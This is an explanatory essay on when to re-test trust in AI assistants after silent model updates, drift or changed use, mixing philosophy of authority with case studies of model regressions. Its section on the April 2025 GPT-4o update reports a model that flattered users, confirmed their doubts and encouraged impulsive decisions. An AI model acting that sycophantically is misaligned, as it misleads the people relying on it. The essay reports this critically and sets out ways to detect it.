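# When to check an AI system again: trust after model updates, drift and changed circumstances

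## What a track record supports and when it lapses

Re-validation means testing an AI system again to find out whether relying on it is still warranted. It is needed because people usually check a system's outputs when they first try it, then stop after seeing good results. A hospital might do this with a program that predicts which patients will get worse, or a firm with an assistant that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). The early checks give users a track record, which consists of the past cases in which somebody checked the system's outputs and the share that proved correct. That record covers one version of the system and the cases that happened to come up, but users must decide whether to rely on the system for the next case, possibly in a new version.

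Staff at a hypothetical accounting practice have checked 400 of an assistant's answers to tax questions against the statutes and the tax authority's guidance, and found 8 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Since 400 answers are only a sample, luck could have pushed the count up or down a little. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. If the assistant's true error rate were 3.9%, the practice would expect to find 15 or 16 errors in a sample of 400, and would find 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 0.9%, it would find 8 or more only 2.5% of the time.

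The interval accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled. It is valid only if the staff judged the 400 answers correctly and those answers are a fair sample of the ones the practice now wants to rely on. The interval would not change if the provider swapped the model, parliament rewrote the rules on depreciation, or the practice took on clients with property abroad.

The track record also consists only of the 400 checked answers. If the practice has used 5,000 answers in all, the other 4,600 make the staff feel much more comfortable but add almost nothing to the record, because nobody knows how many of them were right. A mistake about a deduction may surface in an audit three years later or never.

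### Trust, reliance and warrant

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance means acting on a system's output without independently confirming that it is right. Either can occur without the other. The student interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) include both the complaint that AI is "terrible at math" and the remark that it is the only option for someone stuck at two in the morning.

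How much people rely on a system is weak evidence of how much they trust it, and even weaker evidence of whether they should. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had replied to it. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them, and carried on without doing either in the rest. The logs don't include clicks on sources or outside searches, so a user who checked the answer elsewhere may well be counted as having accepted it.

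How strong trust is and whether it is warranted are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, for instance, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Many of the philosophers in that entry add that trust proper can be betrayed, but this doesn't change the grounds for following an assistant's tax answers. Users can act only on the evidence they have, so their trust is warranted when they have good evidence that the system is reliable enough for the use in question. After an unannounced change for the worse, the practice's trust is no longer well-grounded, although everything its staff know still supports it. Once they learn that such changes happen, their evidence is weaker, even if nothing has changed.

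Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a causal test. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that making the system worse would, at least in theory, lower the trust. In their counterexample, a user trusts a program because its interface is attractive. Good interfaces and good models often come from the same large budgets, so a program's look correlates with its quality, but this user would still trust the program after the model had deteriorated. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good.

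The accounting practice's trust passes this test only while the staff check answers. During that time, they would have noticed if the assistant had started making more errors, and their confidence would have dropped. Once the checking stops, the assistant could get twice as many answers wrong and the partners would feel much as they did before, at least until a client complained. Trust can therefore stop being justified without feeling any different. It may even grow. The perspective article *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when repeated satisfactory use raises reliance faster than independent evidence warrants, while severe failures are too rare to correct it.

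### What has to stay the same

An AI system's track record supports relying on it now only if the system, the kind of case, and the user's situation and purposes are all still the same, or nearly so. These correspond to the parts of Russell Hardin's formula "A trusts B to do X", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where A is the user, B is the system and X is the kind of case. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists changes that call for re-validation, including one of each kind: a new model, a new patient population and a new workflow. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe trust based on a track record as trust in the evaluation. They say the evaluation assumes that the data are correct and representative, that nothing shifts significantly over time, and that the measure captures what the user actually wants. These assumptions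 concern cases and purposes, and they presuppose a fixed model, which suits a program on a hospital's own computers better than one that a provider serves over the internet.

Most users of a language model don't have their own copy of it. Their software sends each question, along with a model name, to an endpoint, the network address where the provider serves the model. The name may refer to a snapshot, a dated version meant to stay fixed, or it may be an alias, which the provider may point at newer versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists six dates between 5 May and 24 November 2026 on which the company released or re-pointed the alias chat-latest. The company recommends other models for production use. If the practice had collected its 400 answers through that alias in early June, the alias would have been updated four times by the time the practice received an answer at the end of November.

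Choosing a fixed version helps up to a point. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights (the numbers a model has learned) and configuration behind a model ID will not change. It adds that changes to the serving infrastructure, including the request router and safety classifiers, can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Fixed versions are also eventually retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. The practice then has to move to a version with which it has no record.

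A track record also depends on the harness, the software around a model, which includes its system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), memory handling and default settings. In November 2026 OpenAI released configurations that pair some of its models with a harness for clinical questions. A user of such a configuration gets the same model in a different product, and a record earned with one harness does not automatically apply to another.

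A silent update is a change to a deployed system that its users are not told about. OpenAI's changelog lists the moves of chat-latest, but they may have been silent for an accountant who uses the model through a tax-software company's product. A stable error rate does not show that the system is unchanged. An update can cause several regressions, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and fix as many old mistakes, leaving the error rate at 2%.

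An assistant's track record can go stale even if the assistant never changes, because the conditions under which it was earned may no longer hold. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system handles, or in the right answers to them, while the system stays the same. When a new tax rate takes effect on 1 January, an answer that was right on 31 December becomes wrong. New clients have a less obvious effect, because they can change the mix of questions. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that whether a doctor or a diagnostic system is more reliable can depend on whether one looks at the whole population, the local community or the patients with one disease. A tax assistant's reliability can likewise depend on which questions one looks at. Suppose 40 of the practice's 400 questions concerned foreign income, and 4 of the 8 errors were among those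 40. The error rate was then 10% for foreign income (a rough figure, since it rests on so few cases) and about 1.1% for everything else. If new clients raise the share of foreign-income questions from a tenth to a half, the unchanged assistant's overall error rate rises to about 5.6%, well above the 3.9% at the top of the original interval.

The user's purposes can change too. Suppose a tax adviser first uses the assistant's answers as a starting point and reads the statute anyway, so an error rate of 2% does little damage. Later, somebody begins pasting the answers straight into letters to clients. The record is still accurate, but it no longer shows that the assistant is reliable enough, because the new use requires a lower error rate.

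Even a check of a single answer can lapse in this way. In the opening example of *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), an AI agent helping a woman called Oma renew her passport checks her draft form and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The check may still be true of the old draft, but it does not justify relying on the new one. The agent was checking the answer, that is, whether one particular output is right. Re-validation means checking whether the source of the answers, the AI system, is still reliable enough to be followed without checking each one.

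### How much of the record survives

Not every change to a system invalidates its track record. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that users learn over time when to trust a system, and that silent changes can undermine this knowledge because it is tied to the system as it was. But they also hold that many changes don't matter to users, and that announcing every one would make the few that do harder to notice.

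Srivastava (2026) tries to put this into rules in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may go into use. For each piece of evidence, the organisation declares which components it depends on (the model, the prompts, the tools, the data and so on) and how critically. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change to one calls for a retest, and a small patch to a peripheral component has no effect. Srivastava describes these settings as illustrative and says the method has not been empirically validated. The method also leaves open how to treat many small patches that each fall below the threshold, which is how a good deal of software changes. Applying the rules requires knowing that a change took place and how large it was, and a provider's customers often lack that information.

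A user who cannot see changes to an AI system has to re-check it on a schedule. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) depicts the evidence behind a decision as a curve that falls over time, faster for some systems than for others, until it crosses a threshold and the system needs certifying again. This picture is useful but a little misleading, because age alone does not weaken a record. If the assistant, the questions and the use were all unchanged, a five-year-old record would be as good as one from last week. Time matters because the chance that something has changed grows with it. When the user does learn of a change, that change is a trigger for immediate re-validation. Srivastava combines the two approaches, with a review when the evidence reaches the end of its set period or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first.

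### The price of checking

If one check takes a tax adviser fifteen minutes, the original 400 took 100 hours. Repeating them after each of four updates would take another 400 hours, which may be more time than the assistant saves. Checking every answer indefinitely would be safer still, but then the practice would not be relying on the assistant at all. Not checking does no harm while the assistant stays as good as it was. But if its error rate has risen from 2% to 6%, every thousand answers contain about 60 mistakes instead of the 20 the partners expect, and some of them end up in tax returns. The practice therefore has to decide how often to check.

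A stale record can lead people to trust a system too little as well as too much. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both models read images. It kept the models' names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A practice that had tested either model on scanned receipts during those three days would have underestimated the corrected model. But later versions are not always better, and Hatherley warns against assuming they are. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues write that trust that exceeds trustworthiness leads to misuse, and trustworthiness that exceeds trust leads to disuse.

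Disuse is harder to notice than overreliance. Overreliance on a tax assistant tends to come to light eventually, in a complaint or an amended return, but an adviser who has stopped asking it about sales tax never sees the answers it would now get right. *Verification Without Distrust* cites experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after watching it fail, even though it did better than the human alternative.

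## Deferring to a better judge while keeping a check on it

An adviser who works out every tax question herself gains nothing from her AI assistant, but if she stops doing so, she may keep following it after it has become a worse judge than she is. Philosophers have long studied this problem in the cases of governments, scientific experts and religious leaders. Joseph Raz, Linda Zagzebski, Jennifer Lackey, Alvin Goldman, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann wrote about people and institutions and did not discuss AI. C. Thi Nguyen comes closest, since his examples of things people trust include search algorithms and online calendars.

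### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. He proposed the service conception of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On this view, an authority is justified by helping people do what they already had reason to do. Under the usual test, the normal justification thesis, a doctor has authority over a patient about medicines if the patient is likely to follow the reasons that already apply to him better by treating the prescription as binding than by weighing those reasons himself.

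Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons rather than simply being weighed alongside them. Raz gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Neither can refuse to comply just because they saw the case differently, since the arbitrator's job was to settle that disagreement. But they may ignore the decision if the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up.

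Raz's argument for replacing reasons is about error rates. Suppose the adviser, working alone, gets 10% of yes-or-no tax questions wrong, the assistant gets 2% wrong, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 116, and the assistant will be right on 98 of those. The adviser will get 20 questions wrong if she always follows the assistant and 100 wrong if she always follows her own judgment. If she gives the assistant's view extra weight but still overrules it in half of the disagreements, and chooses which ones no better than chance, she will get 60 wrong.

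But the adviser need not choose at random when to overrule the assistant. In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley (2023) points out that people with no special command of a subject sometimes know one relevant fact about the case, which he calls accidental expertise. The adviser may know that the client sold the house in March, a fact missing from the question. If she overrules the assistant on 20 questions of this kind and is right on 15, she removes 15 errors and adds 5, so her total falls from 20 errors to 10.

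Raz also holds that authority depends on the person and the subject. A pharmacologist has little reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe to take, though she should defer to it about other things. The practice's assistant got 10% of its answers on foreign income wrong, a far higher error rate than on any other subject. A colleague who specialises in foreign income and gets 5% of those questions wrong should rely on her own judgement there and follow the assistant on everything else.

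Raz separates clear mistakes from large ones. When someone adds up thirty numbers, the total may be off by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. People could therefore reject clear mistakes without redoing the addition, but they would have to redo every sum to reject all large ones.

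In the 2006 article, Raz adds the condition that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable, because an authority can help only people who are able to know that it is one. He also says that people should inquire further when more is at stake.

### When the authority changes

Under the normal justification thesis, an authority's standing depends on how well it judges now. If the assistant's error rate rises from 2% to 15%, the adviser will make 150 errors in 1,000 questions by following it, compared with 100 by using her own judgment. The assistant therefore loses its authority over her on the day of the change, even if nobody notices.

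If the assistant's error rate rose to 6%, it would keep that authority, because the adviser's own rate is 10%. But Raz compares the authority only with the subject's own unaided judgment, so an assistant that passes his test may still not warrant trust. A 6% error rate may be too high for letters that go straight to clients, in which case the adviser would do best to check the statute rather than rely on the assistant or her own memory.

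An AI system's authority varies with the kind of question and the user, so an update can end it for one kind of question but not others, or for a partner but not a trainee. The practice therefore has to re-test the system separately on each kind of question. Authority can also end because the user's own judgment improves.

Raz's knowability condition has a more awkward consequence when a provider keeps changing the assistant without announcing it and the practice has no way to test the assistant. The adviser then cannot know that the assistant is still the better judge, so it cannot serve as an authority for her, even if every change is an improvement.

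Raz's account of pre-emption rules out acting on the excluded reasons, but she may still think about them. She could therefore write down her own answer to some of the questions, follow the assistant anyway, and count how often the two answers differ. In the example, disagreements would rise from 116 per 1,000 to 220 when the assistant's error rate reached 15%. She could tell from this rise that something had changed, without knowing who was right in any particular case.

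Quigley doubts that people can or should separate thought from action in this way. He thinks that if somebody has thought about a case and found a good reason for an exception, it would be bizarre to ignore that reason. His main objection is that authority cannot be piecemeal, knowable and exclusionary (able to rule out acting on one's own reasons) all at once. To find out whether the authority is good enough in a particular case, people have to think about the case and act on what they conclude.

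Quigley gives the example of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in early 2020 advised most of the public against wearing masks, apparently because it feared that medical staff would run short. People with no medical training could see that the advice was inconsistent. They could reasonably reconsider the advice on masks, but they would have been mistaken to conclude that the agency was also wrong about vaccines. Quigley calls errors like this suspicious, meaning that they are visible enough to make people think but not so obvious that people can reject the advice on sight.

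He suggests replacing exclusion with a habit of obedience that unusual circumstances interrupt. Commuters take the same route every day without thinking, until they see a construction site. This describes triggers well. The adviser follows the assistant until, for example, it cites a repealed section or the provider announces a new model.

But habit provides no schedule for checking the system, so the adviser also needs to put dates for checks in her calendar. Quigley says commuters needn't search for construction sites every morning, which is sensible, since a closed road is hard to miss. A silent update, however, may produce wrong answers that read just like the right ones, so nothing interrupts the habit.

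### Authority over beliefs

Raz was mainly concerned with what people should do, but a tax assistant's answers are about what is true. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski applied his idea to belief. According to *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), her pre-emption view is that someone who realises that an authority believes something should adopt that belief and replace all their earlier reasons about the matter with the fact that the authority believes it. The 2015 article calls this approach "Hobbesian" and argues that its results are problematic.

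Lackey objects that the view leaves people no way to notice when a source has gone wrong. Suppose that after a bad update the assistant tells a furniture retailer with a turnover of £5 million that it need not register for VAT. The adviser has excellent reasons to think this is false, but if the assistant counts as an authority, she is supposed to set those reasons aside. The same would apply to followers whose religious leader tells them something monstrous. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, weighing an expert's word as evidence alongside everything else they know.

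Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited version of pre-emption. They treat an authority's belief as an undercutting defeater, which is evidence that someone's reasons do not support her conclusion as she thought. For example, a person who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall can no longer conclude from the wall's look that it is red, even though it may still be red. Learning what an authority believes gives a layperson good reason to think that the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she did, so she should stop relying on her own evaluation. They accept that this will sometimes lead people to the wrong conclusion. Someone who correctly adds numbers in her head may rationally have to give up the result when an expert disagrees, even if the expert has made a mistake.

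On their view, deference need not be blind, because a defeater can itself be defeated. If the layperson learns that the expert was drunk, or that he is no expert, she no longer has reason to think his evaluation better than hers, so her own reasons count again. For the adviser, learning that the provider has replaced the model would weaken the defeater, and a bad test result would remove it.

This answers Lackey only in part. The first sign that a source has gone wrong is often that it says something false, and a person can recognise the falsehood only by using the reasons that the authority is supposed to have pre-empted. *Preemptive Authority* argues that laypeople can still reject some outrageous expert judgments, but that outrageousness alone is not a reason to reject one, because some outrageous judgments are true. Between April 2021 and March 2023, for example, a British company could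 deduct 130% of what it spent on much new machinery. An adviser who treated any deduction larger than the expense as a clear mistake would have wrongly corrected an assistant that applied this rule.

Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends Constantin and Grundmann's argument against Lackey and allows rational disagreement with authorities only in limited cases. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some qualified versions of preemptionism cannot explain how a layperson and an authority could rationally keep disagreeing. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, still holds that laypeople can take experts' authority seriously while subjecting them to rational scrutiny.

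The outcome of this debate matters less for someone who re-validates. In a scheduled test, the adviser compares the assistant's answers with the statute or with the tax authority's rulings, and she need not rely on her own hunches. She gets evidence about the assistant without using the reasons that pre-emption excludes. Lackey's objection still applies to a user who never tests the assistant and waits for an answer to strike her as odd.

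### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Checking on a schedule may be rational but incompatible with trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), Nguyen describes a form of trust in which people rely on something and stop deliberating about whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope puts the question out of her mind and climbs. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they depend on far more things than they have the attention to question. It lets them use a phone's calendar almost as they use their own memory. It also makes them very vulnerable, and he considers trusting outside resources in this way too hastily a kind of gullibility.

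An adviser can trust the assistant and still plan to test it, because she can stop deliberating about whether to trust it without settling the question for good. Climbers inspect their ropes on the ground, at intervals and after a hard fall, which is partly why they don't need to think about them on the wall. Likewise, an adviser who knows she will test the assistant on the first of the month can stop wondering about it until then.

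Triggers are harder to reconcile with Nguyen's attitude, because somebody has to watch for them. A firm can have one colleague read the provider's announcements and run the tests, while everyone else follows the assistant's answers without questioning them. That colleague doesn't trust the assistant in Nguyen's sense, at least while checking it. An accountant who practises alone has to do both jobs, and may either forget to watch for changes or start doubting every answer.

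Jäger, in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, argues that an appeal to trust fails to support pre-emption. According to that appeal, trusting an authority makes one vulnerable and so requires lowering one's guard, which supposedly means giving up one's own reasons even as a backup. Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply to the adviser's reasons about a particular deduction. She could lower her guard there and still want to know whether the provider had replaced the model.

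### Checking the source instead of every answer

Raz's drunk arbitrator and the climber's rope both suggest a compromise in which the adviser follows the assistant's answers without checking them, but re-validates the assistant on a schedule and when a trigger event occurs. Some game theorists model trust as checking less often.

To test the assistant, the adviser still has to check some answers, but mainly to learn how reliable the rest are. She might look up 50 answers drawn at random from last month's work, correcting any mistakes she finds. This is different from looking up one answer because a client is about to sell his company on the strength of it, when she needs to know whether that particular answer is right. The 50 have to come from ordinary work, because textbook questions would only show how well the assistant answers textbook questions.

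Testing a sample also lets the practice use a better judge than its own staff. It could pay an outside specialist to review 50 answers, though not 5,000. The practice would then be deferring to the specialist, and that trust also needs a track record. But the specialist remains the same person, whereas an AI system can be replaced overnight by a different model under the same name.

The compromise limits the damage from a decline but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the practice uses 100 answers a week and runs a test every eight weeks that always catches a decline. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 15% just after a test, the staff will use 800 answers before they find out, and about 120 of them will be wrong instead of 16. If the jump is equally likely on any day, the staff will use an average of about 60 wrong answers before the next test instead of 8. A trigger shortens the delay if the change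 leaves a visible sign.

Testing the source also does not protect against rare disasters. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is so bad that it would ruin a client. A random sample of 50 would contain no such answer about 95% of the time, and the assistant would pass. When a mistake in an answer would be intolerable, the adviser has to check that answer before acting on it, however good the assistant's record is. This fits Raz's remark that people should inquire further when more is at stake. Testing the source and checking individual answers therefore cannot fully replace each other.

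### How a weaker judge can test a stronger one

An obvious objection is that the adviser's test is worthless unless she can tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong, and if she could do that, she wouldn't need the assistant. The objection is strongest for users who know much less than she does, such as a client who uses the same assistant at home.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman addresses a version of this problem, asking how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

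Several of these are weak when the expert is a language model. Novices often cannot follow an expert's argument, so they judge the expert by how well he debates, and a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Agreement helps only if the others judge at least partly independently. When a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his credibility, and neither does agreement between two tax products that run on the same model add to theirs. A published evaluation of a model is a kind of credential, but it applies only to the version the evaluators tested.

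Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can judge, from exoteric ones, which anybody can judge. A novice can assemble a track record because a statement that is esoteric now can become exoteric later. Only an astronomer can work out today that there will be an eclipse at a certain place in a hundred years, but on the day everyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a client who cannot judge today whether a deduction is lawful will have a much better idea once the tax authority has accepted or rejected it.

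This works well for astronomers, but less well for a source that keeps changing. The tax authority may take three years to examine a return, and the alias in the earlier example switched versions four times in six months. By the time the client learned how good the advice was, he would have a track record for a version that had been replaced years earlier.

The practice can avoid the delay by testing the assistant on old cases. Staff can give the current version questions on which the tax authority or a court has already ruled, leave out the ruling, and see whether the assistant reaches the same result. They need to know the outcomes, but they don't need to be able to work them out themselves. They have to drop cases whose rulings are out of date because the law has changed. Published rulings may also make the assistant look more reliable than it is, because its developer may have trained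 the model on them, so the practice's own closed files are safer to use.

If the provider still serves the old snapshot, the practice is much like Goldman's novice with two experts. It can put the same questions to both versions and send the specialist only those where the answers differ. That would find most regressions while taking little of the specialist's time, though it would miss mistakes that both versions make.

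Checking an answer also often takes less skill than producing it. A trainee who could not have written the assistant's advice on foreign pensions can open the statute and see whether the cited section exists and is still in force. But if the assistant cites the right section and misreads it, the trainee will probably miss the mistake, and the practice will need the specialist to catch it.

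## Changes to the system behind an unchanged name

The accounting practice knows its assistant by the name on the screen, but a provider can change much of the system without changing that name. Customers who write their own software can pin the model, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. Pinning keeps the model the same, but other parts of the system can still change.

| What changes | What happens to the answers | Does pinning a snapshot protect the customer? |
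|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training makes the model respond differently to the same question | Yes |
| Version behind an alias | A different model answers | Yes, because the customer no longer uses the alias |
| System prompt | New standing instructions make answers shorter or more cautious, for example | Only if the customer writes the system prompt |
| Default reasoning effort | The model works for more or less time before it answers | Only if the customer's software sets the level |
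| Memory and context handling | The model receives more or less of the earlier conversation | Only if the customer's software decides what to send |
| Serving software and numerical precision | The same weights produce different text | No |
| Routing | A request goes to another model or another server | It should prevent a switch of model, but not a badly configured server |
| Retirement of a version | The customer has to move to another model | No, pinning only postpones the move |

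The practice can't pin anything if it buys its assistant from a tax-software company, and neither can someone using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Some settings in such products also vary from one question to the next without any update. Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model* describes a control that lets paying users choose how much thinking the GPT-5.6 Sol model does, or let ChatGPT increase it when a question seems to need more. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), paying subscribers who use up their GPT-6 messages get a different model, GPT-6 Luna. An adviser who asks many questions in one afternoon may therefore build up a track record for the assistant that includes answers from two models.

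### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared GPT-4 snapshots from March and June 2023, both now long out of date. It tested whether each could tell prime numbers (divisible only by 1 and themselves) from composite ones. The March snapshot was right 84.0% of the time and the June snapshot 51.1%, barely better than chance. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

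The first version of the paper reported a far bigger fall for GPT-4, from 97.6% to 2.4%, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with those figures. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out and tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, while the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. They concluded that the snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only the usual guess had changed.

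Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, which produced the 84% and 51% averages. GPT-4's accuracy on primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as before, but its accuracy on composites rose from 70.4% to 99.8%.

The March snapshot did much better on Chen and colleagues' composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because Chen's were easier. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out all numbers with such small factors, so that a model couldn't succeed just by looking at the last digit.

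Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model acquires its capabilities mainly in a long and expensive first round of training. Providers then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

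The length of the answers partly supports them. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and GPT-4's March snapshot wrote 638 characters on average, while the June snapshot wrote about 4, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March snapshot's accuracy was 59.6% and the June snapshot's was 51.0%. Most of the 33-point gap therefore appeared only when the prompt contained an instruction that the June snapshot did not follow.

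The two teams disagree about how much reasoning the March snapshot did. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it listed the possible divisors and then stated, without doing the division, that none of them divided the number. Chen and colleagues inspected eight answers and judged the logic mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic mistakes. The step-by-step instruction raised the snapshot's accuracy by 24 points, so the steps probably helped, though perhaps only on numbers with small factors.

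For a user, the distinction between capability and behaviour affects the remedy more than the need to re-validate. A track record describes behaviour, so it becomes out of date when the behaviour changes, even if the capability remains. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the distinction is little comfort to somebody whose prompts have stopped working. But if the capability remains, a new prompt may restore the old results with less work than switching providers.

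The same distinction applies to the study's test of programming. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the newer snapshot added ordinary text around the code, and that the first version of the paper never tested whether the code was correct. But a customer's software that ran the output directly would still have stopped working.

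The accounting practice could easily repeat the mistake with the prime numbers. If its test set contained only deductions that the tax authority had allowed, an update that made the assistant approve everything would look like an improvement, so the set also needs deductions that the authority refused.

### Prompts that get worse

A customer relies on a model together with a prompt, and an update can help one prompt while harming another. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested this with five versions of GPT-3.5 released between March 2022 and September 2023. They used four prompts to ask whether a text was toxic, and applied them to 1,000 public comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

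The researchers treated every pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons across the prompts and the two sets of texts. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, and by more than 5 percentage points in 33. Most of these pairs were not silent updates, but developers who used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo received one of the changes automatically when OpenAI moved the alias from the March 2023 snapshot to the June one. With that change, accuracy on the public comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% for the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% for a prompt that included two worked examples.

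The study also shows that accuracy can fall when developers are forced to switch models. OpenAI planned to retire a model called text-davinci-003 in January 2024. With a prompt that explained in detail what counts as toxic, that model classified 93.8% of the public comments correctly. Its replacement classified 73.3% correctly with the same prompt and 82.0% with the prompt that included worked examples. A developer who re-tested only the old prompt would have seen the drop in accuracy but not that a different prompt could recover part of it.

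In 87.9% of the cases where an update improved overall accuracy, at least one previously correct answer became wrong (a regression). About 90% of the regressions on the GitHub texts involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of that set. The model's consistency was little help in predicting regressions, since 63.8% of them occurred where it had given the same answer in all 20 runs. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of similar cases separately, recording which prompt goes with which model version, and allowing for random variation between runs.

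One weakness of the study is that only 41 of the 1,000 public comments were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have been right 95.9% of the time, more often than any combination of model and prompt in the study. Some of the changes in accuracy may therefore show only that a model had become more or less likely to call a comment toxic, much like GPT-4's change of guess about primes. Ma and colleagues report similar results on F1, which also accounts for how many of the toxic texts a model finds.

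### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

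OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the good results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

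OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had the older version by late Tuesday. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had received the old model, a new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

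Users' approval was misleading evidence here, since many liked the new version partly because it was too agreeable. Under Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' causal test, warranted trust should fall when a system gets worse. But a tax adviser who wrote "surely my client can deduct this" to the new version would have been more likely to get a yes, and might have trusted the assistant more as a result.

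The practice's old test questions might not have revealed the problem either. If they were neutral questions, such as "Is this expense deductible?", they gave the model no opinion to agree with. To detect sycophancy, the staff would have to ask some questions twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer suggested.

OpenAI also did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, whether "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations.

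### The same weights with worse results

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers even though the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the systems that ran the models. Pinning a model snapshot would not have prevented any of these faults.

On 5 August the company's systems began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same server as the original question, so one user could get a series of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

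The second fault, which began on 25 August, was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and programs could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing among the likely ones. Some of Anthropic's calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens as most probable. As a result, the system sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

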